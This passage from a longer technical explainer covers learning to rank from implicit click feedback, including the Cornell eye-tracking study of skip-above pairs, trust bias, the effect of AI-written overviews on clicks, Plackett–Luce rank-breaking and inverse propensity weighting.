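There are far more BPR pairs than skip-above pairs, because the user need not have seen the losing item. The Rossmann purchases alone give more than a billion, so the training method draws pairs at random. Most random items are easy to rank below a purchase and soon contribute nothing to training. Milogradskii and colleagues compared random sampling with an adaptive method that looks for pairs that are harder to rank. On a dataset of film ratings, the adaptive method cut the number of passes through the data from 350 to 85 and raised the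 ranking-quality score from 0.388 to 0.401. They also found that some widely used versions of BPR lost up to half of its performance by departing from the original design, while a carefully tuned version came close to the best recent methods.

BPR remains in wide use. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) calls the BPR loss the standard objective for implicit feedback, but argues that pulling users towards the items they chose and away from the rest systematically distorts what the model learns in favour of popular items. Researchers are also still studying how to choose the losing items, as in *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* (2026). The model learns most from losing items that it already expects the user to like, but these are presumably also the ones the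 user is most likely to have chosen if they had seen them.

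## Do users choose as the rule assumes?

Training on skip-above pairs makes sense only if most of the pairs are right, and a click log can't show whether they are. Checking them requires watching people search and then collecting explicit judgements of the same results, which a team at Cornell University did. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) first reported the results, and a longer account by Joachims and colleagues (2007) also covers query chains.

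### The Cornell experiment

Every participant answered the same ten questions, starting from Google and typing whatever queries they liked. Five questions asked for a particular page, such as the home page of Michael Jordan, the statistician, and five asked for a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. The first phase had 34 undergraduates, 29 of them with usable eye-tracking data, and the second had 22 participants, 16 with usable data. A server between the students and Google removed the advertisements and, in the second phase, controlled the order of the results. Of the 16 students, six saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page, usually ten results, in reverse. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected that the results had been manipulated.

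The eye-tracker recorded fixations, which are pauses of roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds in which a reader takes in most information. The researchers counted a result as viewed if at least one fixation fell on or near it.

Five other people then judged the results. For each results page from the first phase, a judge saw the snippets in random order, so that Google's ranking could not influence them, and ranked them by how promising they looked, with ties allowed. The researchers avoided trained assessors because they wanted to test the quality of explicit feedback from ordinary users. When two judges both had a preference between two snippets, they agreed 89.5% of the time. In the second phase, judges ranked the combined results of all the queries a student made for a question, and agreement fell to 82.5%, perhaps because the sets were larger. They also ranked the pages behind those snippets,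 with 86.4% agreement.

### Whether people saw what they skipped

On average, the students read the results from top to bottom. They looked at the first two within two or three fixations but took noticeably longer to reach the third. Only five or six results fitted on the screen, and the students examined those fairly thoroughly before scrolling. The table shows how often a student had viewed each link before clicking.

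| Link clicked | Viewed link 1 | Viewed link 2 | Viewed link 3 | Viewed link 4 | Viewed link 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.6% | 56.8% | 30.2% | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 90.5% | 47.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 73.9% | 82.6% | 95.7% | 47.8% | 21.7% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 53.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 54.5% | 63.6% | 81.8% | 63.6% | 100.0% |

The students had looked at link 2 before 82.6% of their clicks on link 3, and at link 1 before 73.9%. So in about a quarter of the "3 over 1" pairs, the student had apparently not looked at link 1. The real share is probably smaller, because the equipment missed some glances. It recorded a look at link 1 before only 90.6% of the clicks on link 1.

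The assumption holds less well for clicks further down the page. Before clicking link 5, students had viewed link 1 only slightly more than half the time. But every percentage in that row of the table is a multiple of one eleventh, so the row may be based on as few as 11 clicks. The table also shows that students had usually not looked beyond the link just below the one they clicked, which supports the decision to make no pairs from links below the last click.

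A fixation also doesn't always mean that the user read the result. *AdSight* (2025) cites earlier work which found that people don't read almost half of the search results they fixate on, because they often skim the page first.

### Position and trust

The reversed lists show that the students did respond to the snippets. The average rank of their clicks was 2.66 in the normal order and 4.03 in the reversed order, and their clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. But if they had clicked the same results regardless of position on a ten-result page, the average rank would have risen to 8.34, so the actual rise was only about a quarter as large.

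This may be because the students didn't reach the good results at the bottom, or because they saw them and still chose something higher. The second explanation is *trust bias*, the tendency to click a high-ranked item because the system ranked it high, even when the user has seen a better one. Joachims and colleagues tested for it with the top two links, which students viewed about equally often overall.

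| Order shown | Link the judges preferred | Clicked only link 1 | Clicked only link 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Link 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Link 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Normal | Neither | 9 | 1 |
| Swapped | Link 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Link 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Swapped | Neither | 11 | 3 |

Students' choices depended on a link's position, not only its relevance. In the normal order, they chose the better link 19 out of 20 times when it came first, but only 2 out of 7 times when it came second. When the top two results were swapped, they chose the better link in 15 of 16 cases when it came first, but only 7 of 17 when it came second. Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.003). If Google's original first result was better by a wide margin whenever it was better, that would not explain both differences, because the swap moved those clear winners into second place. When the judges had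 no preference, the first link got 20 of the 24 clicks.

Whether trust was the cause is less certain. The 2005 report concluded that users have substantial trust in the search engine, but the 2007 version concludes only that position has a substantial influence, and offers trust as a conjecture. The caution seems right, because in the first phase students had looked at link 2 before only 56.8% of their clicks on link 1. Some students who chose a worse first link had therefore probably not seen the better one below it, and the published counts don't separate them from students who had seen both. Not looking may also be a sign of trust, as in Ma's model of the user who stops at the first item because the engine put it there, but it is different from seeing a better link and rejecting it.

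*In Google we trust*, a separate paper by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues from the same team, argues more firmly for trust. It also reports that students examined the degraded lists more closely but were less successful with them. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found something similar when they moved the result people needed to a lower position. People searched for longer and found it less often, especially when looking for information rather than a particular site.

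Trust bias distorts skip-above pairs less than it distorts raw click counts. The rule makes a pair only when a user skips a higher link and clicks a lower one, which goes against the bias. In the ten swapped-order cases where a student clicked only the worse top link, the rule therefore produces no preference between the two links.

### The effect of the other results

A click also depends on what else is on the page. Joachims and colleagues call this *quality-of-context bias*. They had judges rank the snippets by relevance, with 1 as the most relevant, and compared the average rank of clicked links. The average was 2.10 in the normal order and 2.45 in the reversed order (p = 0.02), so students clicked less relevant links when the top of the list was poor. The 2005 report gives a larger gap, 2.67 against 3.27, but it combines the normal and swapped orders and counts only clicks on the first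 five links.

This is another reason not to treat a click as a relevance label, since users might click a page when the results around it are poor but not when they are good. A skip-above pair is less affected because it compares two links from the same list.

### How often the pairs were right

The researchers scored each rule by taking the pairs it produced, leaving out those the judge had ranked as equal, and counting how often the judge preferred the same link.

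| Rule | Phase one | Phase two, normal | Phase two, swapped | Phase two, reversed | Phase two, all | Phase two, judged on pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between judges | 89.5% | – | – | – | 82.5% | 86.4% |
| Clicked link over every skipped link above it | 80.8% | 88.0% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 83.1% | 78.2% |
| Last click only, over every skipped link above it | 83.1% | 89.7% | 77.9% | 84.6% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
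| Later click over earlier click | 67.2% | 75.0% | 36.8% | 28.6% | 46.9% | 64.3% |
| Clicked link over a skipped link just above it | 82.3% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 79.5% | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| Clicked link over an unclicked link just below it | 84.1% | 75.6% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 67.4% |

(All columns except the last use judgements of snippets.)

In the first phase, skip-above pairs agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time (±3.6 points). Joachims and colleagues consider this fairly close to the 89.5% agreement between judges, which is a practical upper limit. But if all errors are independent, these figures imply that each judge was right about 94% of the time and the clicks about 85%, so wrong pairs were nearly three times as common among clicks as among judgements. Some of these "errors" may be real differences of opinion, because the judges were not the people searching. In the second phase,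 skip-above pairs agreed with the judges about as often as the judges agreed with one another.

The pairs from the last-click rule were 83.1% accurate in the first phase. The pairs it discards, which come from earlier clicks, were 67.1% accurate in that phase and 77.5% accurate in the second.

The rule that prefers a clicked link to the unclicked link just below it scored highest in the first phase, at 84.1%, but this score is misleading because Google's first result is usually better than its second. A student who blindly clicked the first link on every page would score 62.4%. Showing the results in reverse order is a fairer test because the rule's pairs then contradict Google's original ranking. The rule scored 70.0% in that test, better than chance but well below the 83.0% for skip-above pairs.

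The same reasoning makes the skip-above result more impressive. A student who blindly clicked the second link on every page would always produce the pair "2 over 1" and be right in only 37.6% of cases. The baseline for skip-above pairs in the normal order is therefore below 50%, yet the pairs were over 80% accurate. Their accuracy also didn't change significantly when the researchers swapped or reversed the results.

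In the second phase, preferring later clicks to earlier ones scored 46.9%, close to chance. In the reversed order it scored 28.6%, so the earlier click was usually the better one in this sample. Joachims and colleagues suggest that students who faced a poor list looked through more of it before their first click, so that click was well informed. Wei and Liu's rule, which ranks clicks from first to last, relies on this kind of behaviour. But the 28.6% figure has a margin of error of 27.5 points, so it is also compatible with chance.

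### Snippets compared with pages

The skip-above rule also assumes that users can judge a page from its snippet. When the judges ranked the pages instead of the snippets, the accuracy of skip-above pairs fell from 83.1% to 78.2%. Accuracy fell by about three points on average for the rules that compare a clicked link with an unclicked one, and none of the individual differences was significant. The snippets therefore seem to have been a decent guide to the pages, at least for questions with short answers.

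The accuracy of the rule that prefers later clicks to earlier ones rose from 46.9% to 64.3%. This rise isn't significant either, but it fits the rule's assumption that people return to the list when a page disappoints them. The snippet they clicked first still looks more promising to a judge who hasn't opened the page.

### Pairs from different queries

The second phase also tested preferences between results of different queries on the same question.

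| Pair | Judged on snippets | Judged on pages |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked link over a link skipped on an earlier list | 70.2% ± 9.7 | 68.0% ± 8.4 |
| Clicked link over a link clicked on an earlier list | 50.6% ± 11.4 | 65.8% ± 11.8 |
| Clicked link over the top two links of an earlier list with no clicks | 84.2% ± 6.1 | 84.5% ± 6.1 |
| Top link of a later list over the top link of an earlier one, ignoring clicks | 69.4% ± 7.8 | 69.4% ± 7.9 |

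The last row gives a baseline. Because people learn to write better queries, the top result of a later query is better than that of an earlier one 69.4% of the time, whatever the user clicks. Pairs that ranked a clicked link above links skipped on an earlier list were right no more often than this, and only 54.6% of the time when the results were shown in reversed order. Pairs that ranked a later link above the top two links of an abandoned list were right much more often, and the order of the results made little difference to them. So the evidence is good for the "oed" example, in which the user clicked nothing on the first list, and weak for most other comparisons between queries. The researchers in this experiment also knew which queries belonged together, which a search engine has to guess.

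### How far the results generalise

The participants were 18 to 23 years old, well educated and used to searching, and Joachims and colleagues warn that less proficient users might behave quite differently. The second phase compared groups of only five or six people. The margins of error are too narrow because the calculation treats every pair as independent. A single click on link 7 can produce six pairs that share the same mistake. No participant had a reason to click dishonestly, whereas a website owner might.

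About ten years later, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment of Pan and colleagues with 25 students in Germany. They used the same three orders but wrote the queries in advance. Google's top result got about 80% of first clicks in the normal order, about 55% when it was moved to second place, and about 50% when it was moved to tenth place, at the bottom of the page. In their statistical model, relevance had much more influence on clicks than position did (F = 33.7 against 8.3), although position had more influence on what people looked at.

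This result is more reassuring for anyone who learns from clicks, but there are two reasons to discount it. Most of the students were taking library or information courses, which may have taught them to search carefully. The students also rated the results themselves, which Schultheiß and colleagues see as an advantage because it captures the searcher's own view. But they gave their ratings after finishing each task, when they knew which link had led to the answer, and this could have raised their ratings of the links they had clicked.

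### Pages with more than ten links

Both experiments removed everything except a single column of ordinary results, which is no longer what most searchers see. AdSERP, a public dataset, contains 2,776 searches on real Google pages from 2022 and 2023, mostly with a commercial purpose. *AllSERP* (Edmonds, 2026) locates and labels the parts of each of these pages, so researchers can compare where people looked with where they clicked. The last column of the table shows the number of clicks on each type of element divided by the number of times it appeared.

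| Element | Share that users fixated | Clicks per 100 shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary result | 55.2% | 10.0 |
| Row of product ads at the top | 99.7% | 17.8 |
| Ad in the main column | 36.4% | 1.7 |
| Box of local businesses | 91.5% | 7.1 |
| "People also ask" box | 43.5% | 0.3 |

Users looked at 44% of the "People also ask" boxes but clicked on only two of 765. These boxes contain related questions, which a person can presumably find useful to read without clicking. If a developer applied the skip-above rule to the whole page, any click below a box would count as a rejection of it. It seems safer to compare ordinary results only with one another.

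The row of product ads poses another problem because no item is above another. In rows of four, the ads received 29%, 22%, 22% and 27% of clicks from left to right, but with only 159 clicks, these differences could easily be chance. An earlier version of *AllSERP* reported that clicks fell from each position to the next, but Edmonds withdrew it after finding problems with how the software had matched clicks to ads. Without a known reading order, a click on the third ad is not good evidence that the user considered the first two.

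### Pages with an AI answer

Google now places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the links for many queries. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, tracked the eyes of 36 people in Melbourne as they worked through ten simulated pages with such summaries. The overview received 59% of the fixation time and the first link received 9%. In an earlier study of pages with only links, which Allawati and colleagues use for comparison, the first link received 31%. People still reached the links in order, and their attention and clicks declined down the list, roughly as with the Cornell students. The skip-above rule's assumption about reading order therefore seems to hold for the links, though people spend less time on each one. The participants could not type their own queries. The researchers had also removed the links inside the overview, so the study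 can't show how people choose between those links and the ordinary results.

The larger change is in how often people click. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a page had an overview, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a source cited in the overview on only 1%. When a page had no overview, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. The difference in clicks on ordinary results remained after the researchers allowed for the length and wording of queries, but overviews may still appear mainly for questions that need fewer clicks.

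Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ruled this out with a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension for two weeks. For some of them, the extension hid every overview and moved the links up to fill the space. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks on outside links per search, compared with 0.61 for those who could not. People who could see the overview clicked no outside link on 72% of these searches, compared with 54% for the others. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked at about the same rate. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, and clicks on the first link fell the most, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search.

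People in the two groups were about equally satisfied with their searches, so the missing clicks probably did not mean that the links had become worse. Many users presumably had their answer already. This matters most for query chains, where the most accurate pairs in the Cornell study came from lists where users clicked nothing. A user who reads an overview and then types a follow-up question leaves the same record as one who rejected the top two links and searched again. The rule would treat both as evidence against those links, even if the first user never looked at them.

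## What a click leaves out

Even if the skip-above rule never made a mistake, a click log would hold less information than a set of full judgements. Each click yields comparisons between only some of the items, and every comparison favours whichever item was lower on the page. A click also doesn't record why the user chose an item or how much better they thought it was. More clicks can make up for the small number of comparisons, but the comparisons would still all favour lower items, and the users' reasons would still be missing.

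### How much information a click carries

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Feedback with N possible outcomes carries at most log₂ N bits.

| Feedback on ten items | Possible outcomes | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| A full ordering | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| Ten relevance labels from 0 to 3 | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| One click or none | 11 | 3.5 |
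| One pairwise judgement | 2 | 1 |

Feedback reaches these limits only if all outcomes are equally likely, but clicks are more predictable. In the German experiment by Schultheiß and colleagues, Google's top result got about 80% of first clicks. A first click that predictable carries at most 1.4 bits, even if the remaining clicks are spread evenly over the other nine links.

A click reveals more about the user's order of preference the further down the list it falls. Under the skip-above rule, a click on link i means that the user prefers it to every link above it. This is true of one in every i possible orders, so the click gives log₂ i bits of information, which is 0 for the first link, 2 for the fourth and 3.3 for the tenth.

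Even when a user considers all ten links and clicks the best one, 36 of the 45 pairs remain unranked, and 362,880 orders fit the click. In *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2022) prove a limit for systems that learn only from clicks of this kind. If such a system must produce sets of orders that contain the user's true order at least 90% of the time, whatever the population is like, its sets must contain about 327,000 orders on average, or 90% of those that fit. A developer can avoid this limit by making assumptions about how people choose, or by accepting a weaker guarantee. If the set only needs to include an order with the right link at the top, ten orders are always enough.

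### Why nine pairs are not nine judgements

A click on the tenth link gives nine skip-above pairs. Nine separate pairwise judgements could carry nine bits, but the click carries only 3.3 because the information in its pairs overlaps. At the start, link 10 is as likely to be better than link 1 as worse, so "10 over 1" rules out half of the possible orders and carries one bit. But an item that beats one rival is probably good, and link 10 is already above link 2 in two thirds of the remaining orders. The second pair therefore adds only 0.58 bits, and the ninth adds 0.15.

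The errors in these pairs are also correlated. One mistaken click on the tenth link can make all nine of its pairs false, whereas it would take nine mistakes to make nine separate judgements false. The Ranking SVM and RankNet both sum a loss over pairs, so they count the mistaken click nine times. They also give a click on the tenth link nine times the weight of a click on the second, although nothing suggests that the user's preference was nine times as strong.

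### How the best item can come last

Suppose a search engine always shows items A, B and C in that order. Every user looks at all three and clicks one, choosing A with probability 4/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 1/7.

In 1,400 searches, A gets 800 clicks, B gets 400 and C gets 200. The clicks on A give no pairs, because nothing is above A. Each click on B gives B over A, and each click on C gives C over A and C over B. A learner that satisfies all 800 pairs must rank C first, B second and A last, the reverse of what users want.

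More clicks would only repeat the error. Testing the ranking on new clicks would not reveal it, because the new pairs would always agree with the reversed ranking. The random constraints in Striver guarded against such a reversal.

Now suppose the engine reverses the list to C, B, A for a random half of the searches. In those searches, a click on A gives the preferences A over B and A over C, a click on B gives B over C, and a click on C gives no preference.

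| Comparison | Always A, B, C | Half A, B, C and half C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0 to 400 | 400 to 200 |
| A against C | 0 to 200 | 400 to 100 |
| B against C | 0 to 200 | 200 to 100 |

(Each column covers 1,400 searches.)

The tallies in the last column are 2:1, 4:1 and 2:1, which are the true ratios. A win enters the log only when the winner is below the loser, and each item in a pair now takes the lower position half the time. The log therefore misses half of A's wins over B and half of B's wins over A, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

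This repair is easy to spoil:

- **Unequal halves.** If the engine reversed only a tenth of the lists, B would still beat A by 9 to 2.
- **Unequal weights.** It might seem fairer to give every click the same total weight, by dividing it among the click's pairs. But A's wins over B always come with a win over C and would count half, while B's wins over A come alone and would count in full. A and B would tie.
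- **Unseen items.** Suppose that half of the users never look at the third item and choose between the other two in the usual proportions. Everyone sees B, which is always in the middle, but A is at the bottom of half the lists. B would then beat A by 13 to 12, although A is twice as popular. Showing all six orders equally often would restore the 2:1 ratio, at the cost of showing many users a worse list.

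If users see every item, the engine doesn't need to change the display. It can pair the clicked item with every other item, including those below it, and the original fixed order then also gives 2:1, 4:1 and 2:1. Wei and Liu's rule does this whenever a user clicks only once. The skip-above rule leaves out the lower items in case users didn't see them, so all of its pairs favour the item placed lower. Including the lower items can distort the ratios if some users don't look at them. If half of the users ignored the third place in the fixed order, A would beat C by 26 to 3 instead of 4 to 1.

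### The Plackett–Luce model

So far, the 2:1 ratio between A and B describes only one list. Applying it to other lists requires a model of how people choose, and the usual one is the *Plackett–Luce model*. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, give each item i a utility θᵢ. A person who chooses from a set S picks item i with probability

P(i from S) = e^θᵢ / (the sum of e^θⱼ over every item j in S)

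This is equivalent to assuming that people add random noise to each utility, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and then choose the item with the highest total. To produce a full ranking, a person picks the best item, then the best of what is left, and so on. In the example, the values of e^θ for A, B and C are in the ratio 4:2:1, so the probability of the ranking A, B, C is 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21. With only two items, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, as *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) points out.

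The model rests on an axiom that R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) states that, under this axiom, the presence or absence of other objects does not affect the choice of one object over another. If C disappears, A still beats B by 2 to 1. An item's share of clicks can change, though. If A disappears, B's share rises from 2/7 to 2/3, which fits the Cornell finding that students clicked less relevant links when the top of the list was poor.

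The axiom is least plausible when two items are nearly the same. If a fourth page is a copy of A, the model gives 4/11 of the clicks to A, 4/11 to the copy and 2/11 to B. It seems more likely that A and its copy would split A's old clicks evenly and B would keep its 2/7. A and B would then look equally popular, although nobody had changed their mind about either.

### When it is safe to split a choice into pairs

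*Rank-breaking* means splitting choices or rankings into pairs. If a person names their top m items out of k, in order, rank-breaking yields m(2k − m − 1)/2 pairs, by the formula in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett–Luce Model* (2019). With ten items, naming only the best gives 9 pairs, ranking the best three gives 24, and ranking all ten gives 45.

Splitting the data into pairs is faster than an exact calculation. If people report only which item they would put tenth, the exact calculation has to sum over 362,880 possible orders of the nine items above it for each person. Splitting avoids this by treating the pairs as independent. They aren't, so the estimate may not be *consistent*, meaning it may not approach the true utilities however much data is collected.

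Azari Soufiani and colleagues worked out exactly which ways of splitting are consistent, a result that Khetan and Oh report and extend. It assumes that people choose according to the Plackett–Luce model, and it has three conditions:

1. The winner of each pair must be an item whose position the answer fixes completely, so that every other item is known to be above it or below it.
2. The winner must be paired with all of the items below it, and these pairs must have equal weight.
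3. The form of the answer must be settled in advance, and only the names of the items may depend on what the person prefers.

Khetan and Oh illustrate this with a partial ordering of six items, a to f. Item a is first, e is fifth and f is last. Items b, c and d fill the places between a and e, with b above c and d's position unknown. The ordering implies 13 pairs, but only six are safe to use: a over each of the other five, and e over f. The pair "b over c" is true, but including it would bias the estimates because the ordering doesn't show whether d is above b.

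The bias can be large when people are asked for the worst item instead of the best. Under the Plackett–Luce model, people with the tastes in the example would name A as the worst with probability 11/105, B with probability 30/105 and C with probability 64/105. A developer who splits each answer into pairs would record that A beats B by 30 to 11, or about 2.7 to 1, instead of the correct 2 to 1 that asking for the best item gives. Collecting more answers would not correct this error.

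A single click meets all three conditions if the user considered every item and the developer pairs the clicked item with all the others. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) bounds how fast the estimate improves. If users chose i or j a total of v times from lists that contained both, the probability that i's observed share of those choices is too high by η or more is at most e^(−2vη²). With 921 such choices, the chance of overstating the share by five percentage points or more is at most 1%.

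The guarantee does not cover skip-above pairs, because the click determines which pairs are recorded. In the fixed order A, B, C, a click on A gives no pairs, a click on B gives one and a click on C gives two. Khetan and Oh exclude such data from their analysis, and the reversed ranking in the example shows that the guarantee can fail badly there.

Consistency also doesn't make the pairs from one click independent. Suppose that ten items are equally popular and each user considers them all. Under the Plackett–Luce model, one click then adds as much to the precision of the estimated utilities as 1.8 judgements of randomly chosen pairs. Software that treats the click's nine pairs as nine independent judgements overstates the evidence fivefold and reports margins of error less than half as wide as they should be.

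### Whole rankings against pairs

The same question arises when people rank several outputs of a language model. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked people to rank K responses to each prompt and then split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compare this with fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the whole ranking. They prove that both methods converge on the true reward, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n rankings. With enough data, fitting whole rankings is more precise. For modest amounts of data, their error bound is smaller for the pairs, but they attribute this to a loose analysis of the whole-ranking method.

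Clicks cannot meet all the conditions these results require. People must rank all K responses, K must be small, the rankings must follow the Plackett–Luce model, and the true reward must be a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows.

Zhu and colleagues also show that estimates that are accurate on average can still lead to bad decisions. They construct a case with four actions in which a system that picks the action with the highest estimated reward gets, on average, at least 0.1 less reward than the best action would give, however many comparisons it has. This happens because the estimates can be far too high for actions that people have rarely compared. They fix this by judging each action by a cautious estimate, near the bottom of the range that the data allow. Click data probably have this problem too, since users rarely compare items from far down the list with anything.

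### Learning from a rating of the top item

Partial feedback can also be a careful rating of one item. In *Online Learning to Rank with Top-k Feedback*, Chaudhuri and Tewari (2016) imagine an app that suggests ways to reduce stress. Each user sees a new ranking of the same m items. Users can look through the whole list, and the app's success depends on all of it, but to protect their privacy and limit their effort, the app asks them to rate only the top suggestion. Unlike a click, the rating is explicit, and the app chooses which item users rate.

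Chaudhuri and Tewari measure *regret*, the app's total shortfall over T users compared with the best single ranking in hindsight. They assume nothing about the users, who could arrive in the worst possible sequence. Whether the app can learn depends on the measure of success.

| Measure of a ranking | What it counts | Regret with only the top item rated |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss | Pairs with an irrelevant item above a relevant one | Grows as T^(2/3), and no method does better |
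| DCG (discounted cumulative gain) | Relevance, with less credit further down | Grows as T^(2/3), and no method does better |
| Precision@n | Relevant items in the top n | Grows no faster than T^(2/3) |
| AUC, NDCG and average precision | The measures above, rescaled for each user | Grows in proportion to T in the worst case |

When regret grows as T^(2/3), the average shortfall per user shrinks toward zero, but cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many users. If users rated every item, regret would usually grow as T^(1/2), and 100 times as many users would be enough. For the measures in the last row, the average shortfall may never disappear.

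The rescaling causes the difference. DCG adds up a separate contribution from each item, so the app can estimate each contribution by sometimes putting that item on top. NDCG divides a user's DCG by the highest DCG any ranking could have achieved for that user, which depends on all of their ratings together, and the app never gets two ratings from the same person.

Suppose that half of the users like only item Y, and the other half like both X and Z. The best ranking by NDCG puts Y first, because the users who like Y like nothing else, and it scores 0.847 on average. In another population, half like only X and half like both Y and Z, so X should come first. Exactly half of the users like each item in both populations, so no method that sees only ratings of the top item can tell them apart. In at least one population, any such method must score about 0.036 per user lower than the best ranking,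 however long it runs. By DCG, every ranking of the three items scores the same in both populations, so the problem doesn't arise.

For queries with changing lists of documents, Chaudhuri and Tewari reach the T^(2/3) rate with several common training losses, including the Ranking SVM's, provided that users rate enough of the top items. But the Ranking SVM's loss is not *calibrated* to NDCG, so minimising it need not maximise NDCG. They prove that with any calibrated loss, regret grows in proportion to T in the worst case if users rate only the top item. This limitation matters because NDCG is a standard measure of search quality.

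### Strength and level

A click on result A looks the same whether result B was nearly as good or useless. This matters most when a developer has to trade one query off against another. Suppose a new ranking is slightly better for nine queries and disastrous for a tenth. Comparisons alone favour it by nine to one, although users might give up the nine small gains to avoid the disaster. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that, for language models, no training method that uses only data on which response people preferred can systematically select the model they would like best. It also reports that adding data on the strength of preferences produced models that people rated more highly.

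How often people choose A over B does not establish how strongly they prefer it. A 2:1 split could arise because everyone mildly prefers A and often wavers, or because two thirds of people strongly want A and the rest strongly want B. The Plackett–Luce model represents both cases as the same modest preference for A, a difference in utility of 0.69. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* finds that the assumptions about strength built into such models do not match real data.

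Choices, like orderings, can't show whether any of the items are good, because adding the same number to every θ leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Direct questions seem to help more with predicting how highly people will rate things than with predicting how they will rank them. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) asked members of the film site MovieLens to guess how they would rate films they had not yet seen, and compared their guesses with predictions from recommender systems trained on up to 33 million ratings.

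| Prediction by | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of one member's films in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 72% |
| Recommenders trained for the study | 0.54 to 0.59 | 64% to 67% |
| MovieLens's own recommender | 0.34 | 56% |

The difference between the members and the trained recommenders in ordering one person's films was not statistically significant. Those recommenders learned from explicit ratings, so systems that have only clicks would presumably predict rating levels even less accurately.

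### Reasons

Someone may click on a film because they like its director or lead actor, or because they want something under 90 minutes. The click doesn't show which reason applies, although each would lead to different recommendations. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) argue in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* that people form preferences over the features of items, not over the items themselves. Someone who writes "I like slow thrillers but can't stand gore" is describing such features, and the description also applies to films they have never come across.

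Cruz and colleagues compared three ways of representing a user: a record of their interactions with items, a profile in ordinary prose, and a table of features that a language model extracted from the profile. For users with little history, predictions from text were substantially better than those from *collaborative filtering*, which infers one person's tastes from the behaviour of similar people. Text remained competitive as histories grew. The table kept most of the text's predictive power and lets a developer inspect what the system has learned about a user. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) had earlier found that written descriptions could also compete with item-based methods for new users.

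Text hasn't always helped so clearly. In *How Useful are Reviews for Recommendation?*, Sachdeva and McAuley (2020) accept that a review expresses much more than a rating, but they found that the gains other researchers reported from using reviews were inconsistent across papers. The systems in those papers predate today's language models, which may be better at extracting preferences from prose. Even so, Cruz and colleagues got their best results by combining all three representations, so the interaction records must have contained information about people's tastes that the written profiles left out.

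## Correcting for where an item was shown

A developer can keep the list's order unchanged and correct the click counts afterwards by giving more weight to clicks in places where users seldom look. Varying the order instead gives many users worse results.

### The examination model

To choose the weights, a developer needs a model of how people click. The simplest is the *examination model*, or position-based model:

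P(click on an item at rank k) = P(a user sees rank k) × P(a user finds the item relevant)

In the position-based model, the probability that a user sees an item, called its propensity, depends only on the item's rank. The probability that the user finds it relevant depends only on the item and the query. In its simplest form, the model assumes that users click an item if and only if they see it and find it relevant, so an unclicked item was either unseen or irrelevant. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, call it a foundational model that remains relevant because it is simple and effective.

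Suppose that an engine shows result A at rank 1 and result B at rank 5 in each of 1,000 searches.

| | A, at rank 1 | B, at rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who see it | 100% | 20% |
| Users who would find it relevant | 30% | 60% |
| Clicks | 300 | 120 |
| Weight of each click | 1 | 5 |
| Weighted clicks | 300 | 600 |

A gets more raw clicks, although twice as many people would find B relevant. Dividing each click by its propensity gives the number of clicks each result would have received if everyone had seen it.

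### Inverse propensity weighting

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, turned this correction into a general method of training. To see why it works, take one user and one item. Let r be 1 if the user would find the item relevant and 0 if not, let o be 1 if the user sees it and 0 if not, and let p be the probability that o is 1. The click is then c = o × r, and the average of the weighted click c/p is

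E[c/p] = r × E[o]/p = r × p/p = r

The weighted click is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that it equals the true relevance on average. So is any sum of weighted clicks. Joachims and colleagues judge a ranking by the sum of the ranks it gives to the relevant results, where lower is better. If a user clicked a result at rank 5, where the propensity is 0.2, that click adds 2/0.2 = 10 to the total of a new ranking that moves the result to rank 2. Unclicked results add nothing, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether they were unseen or irrelevant.

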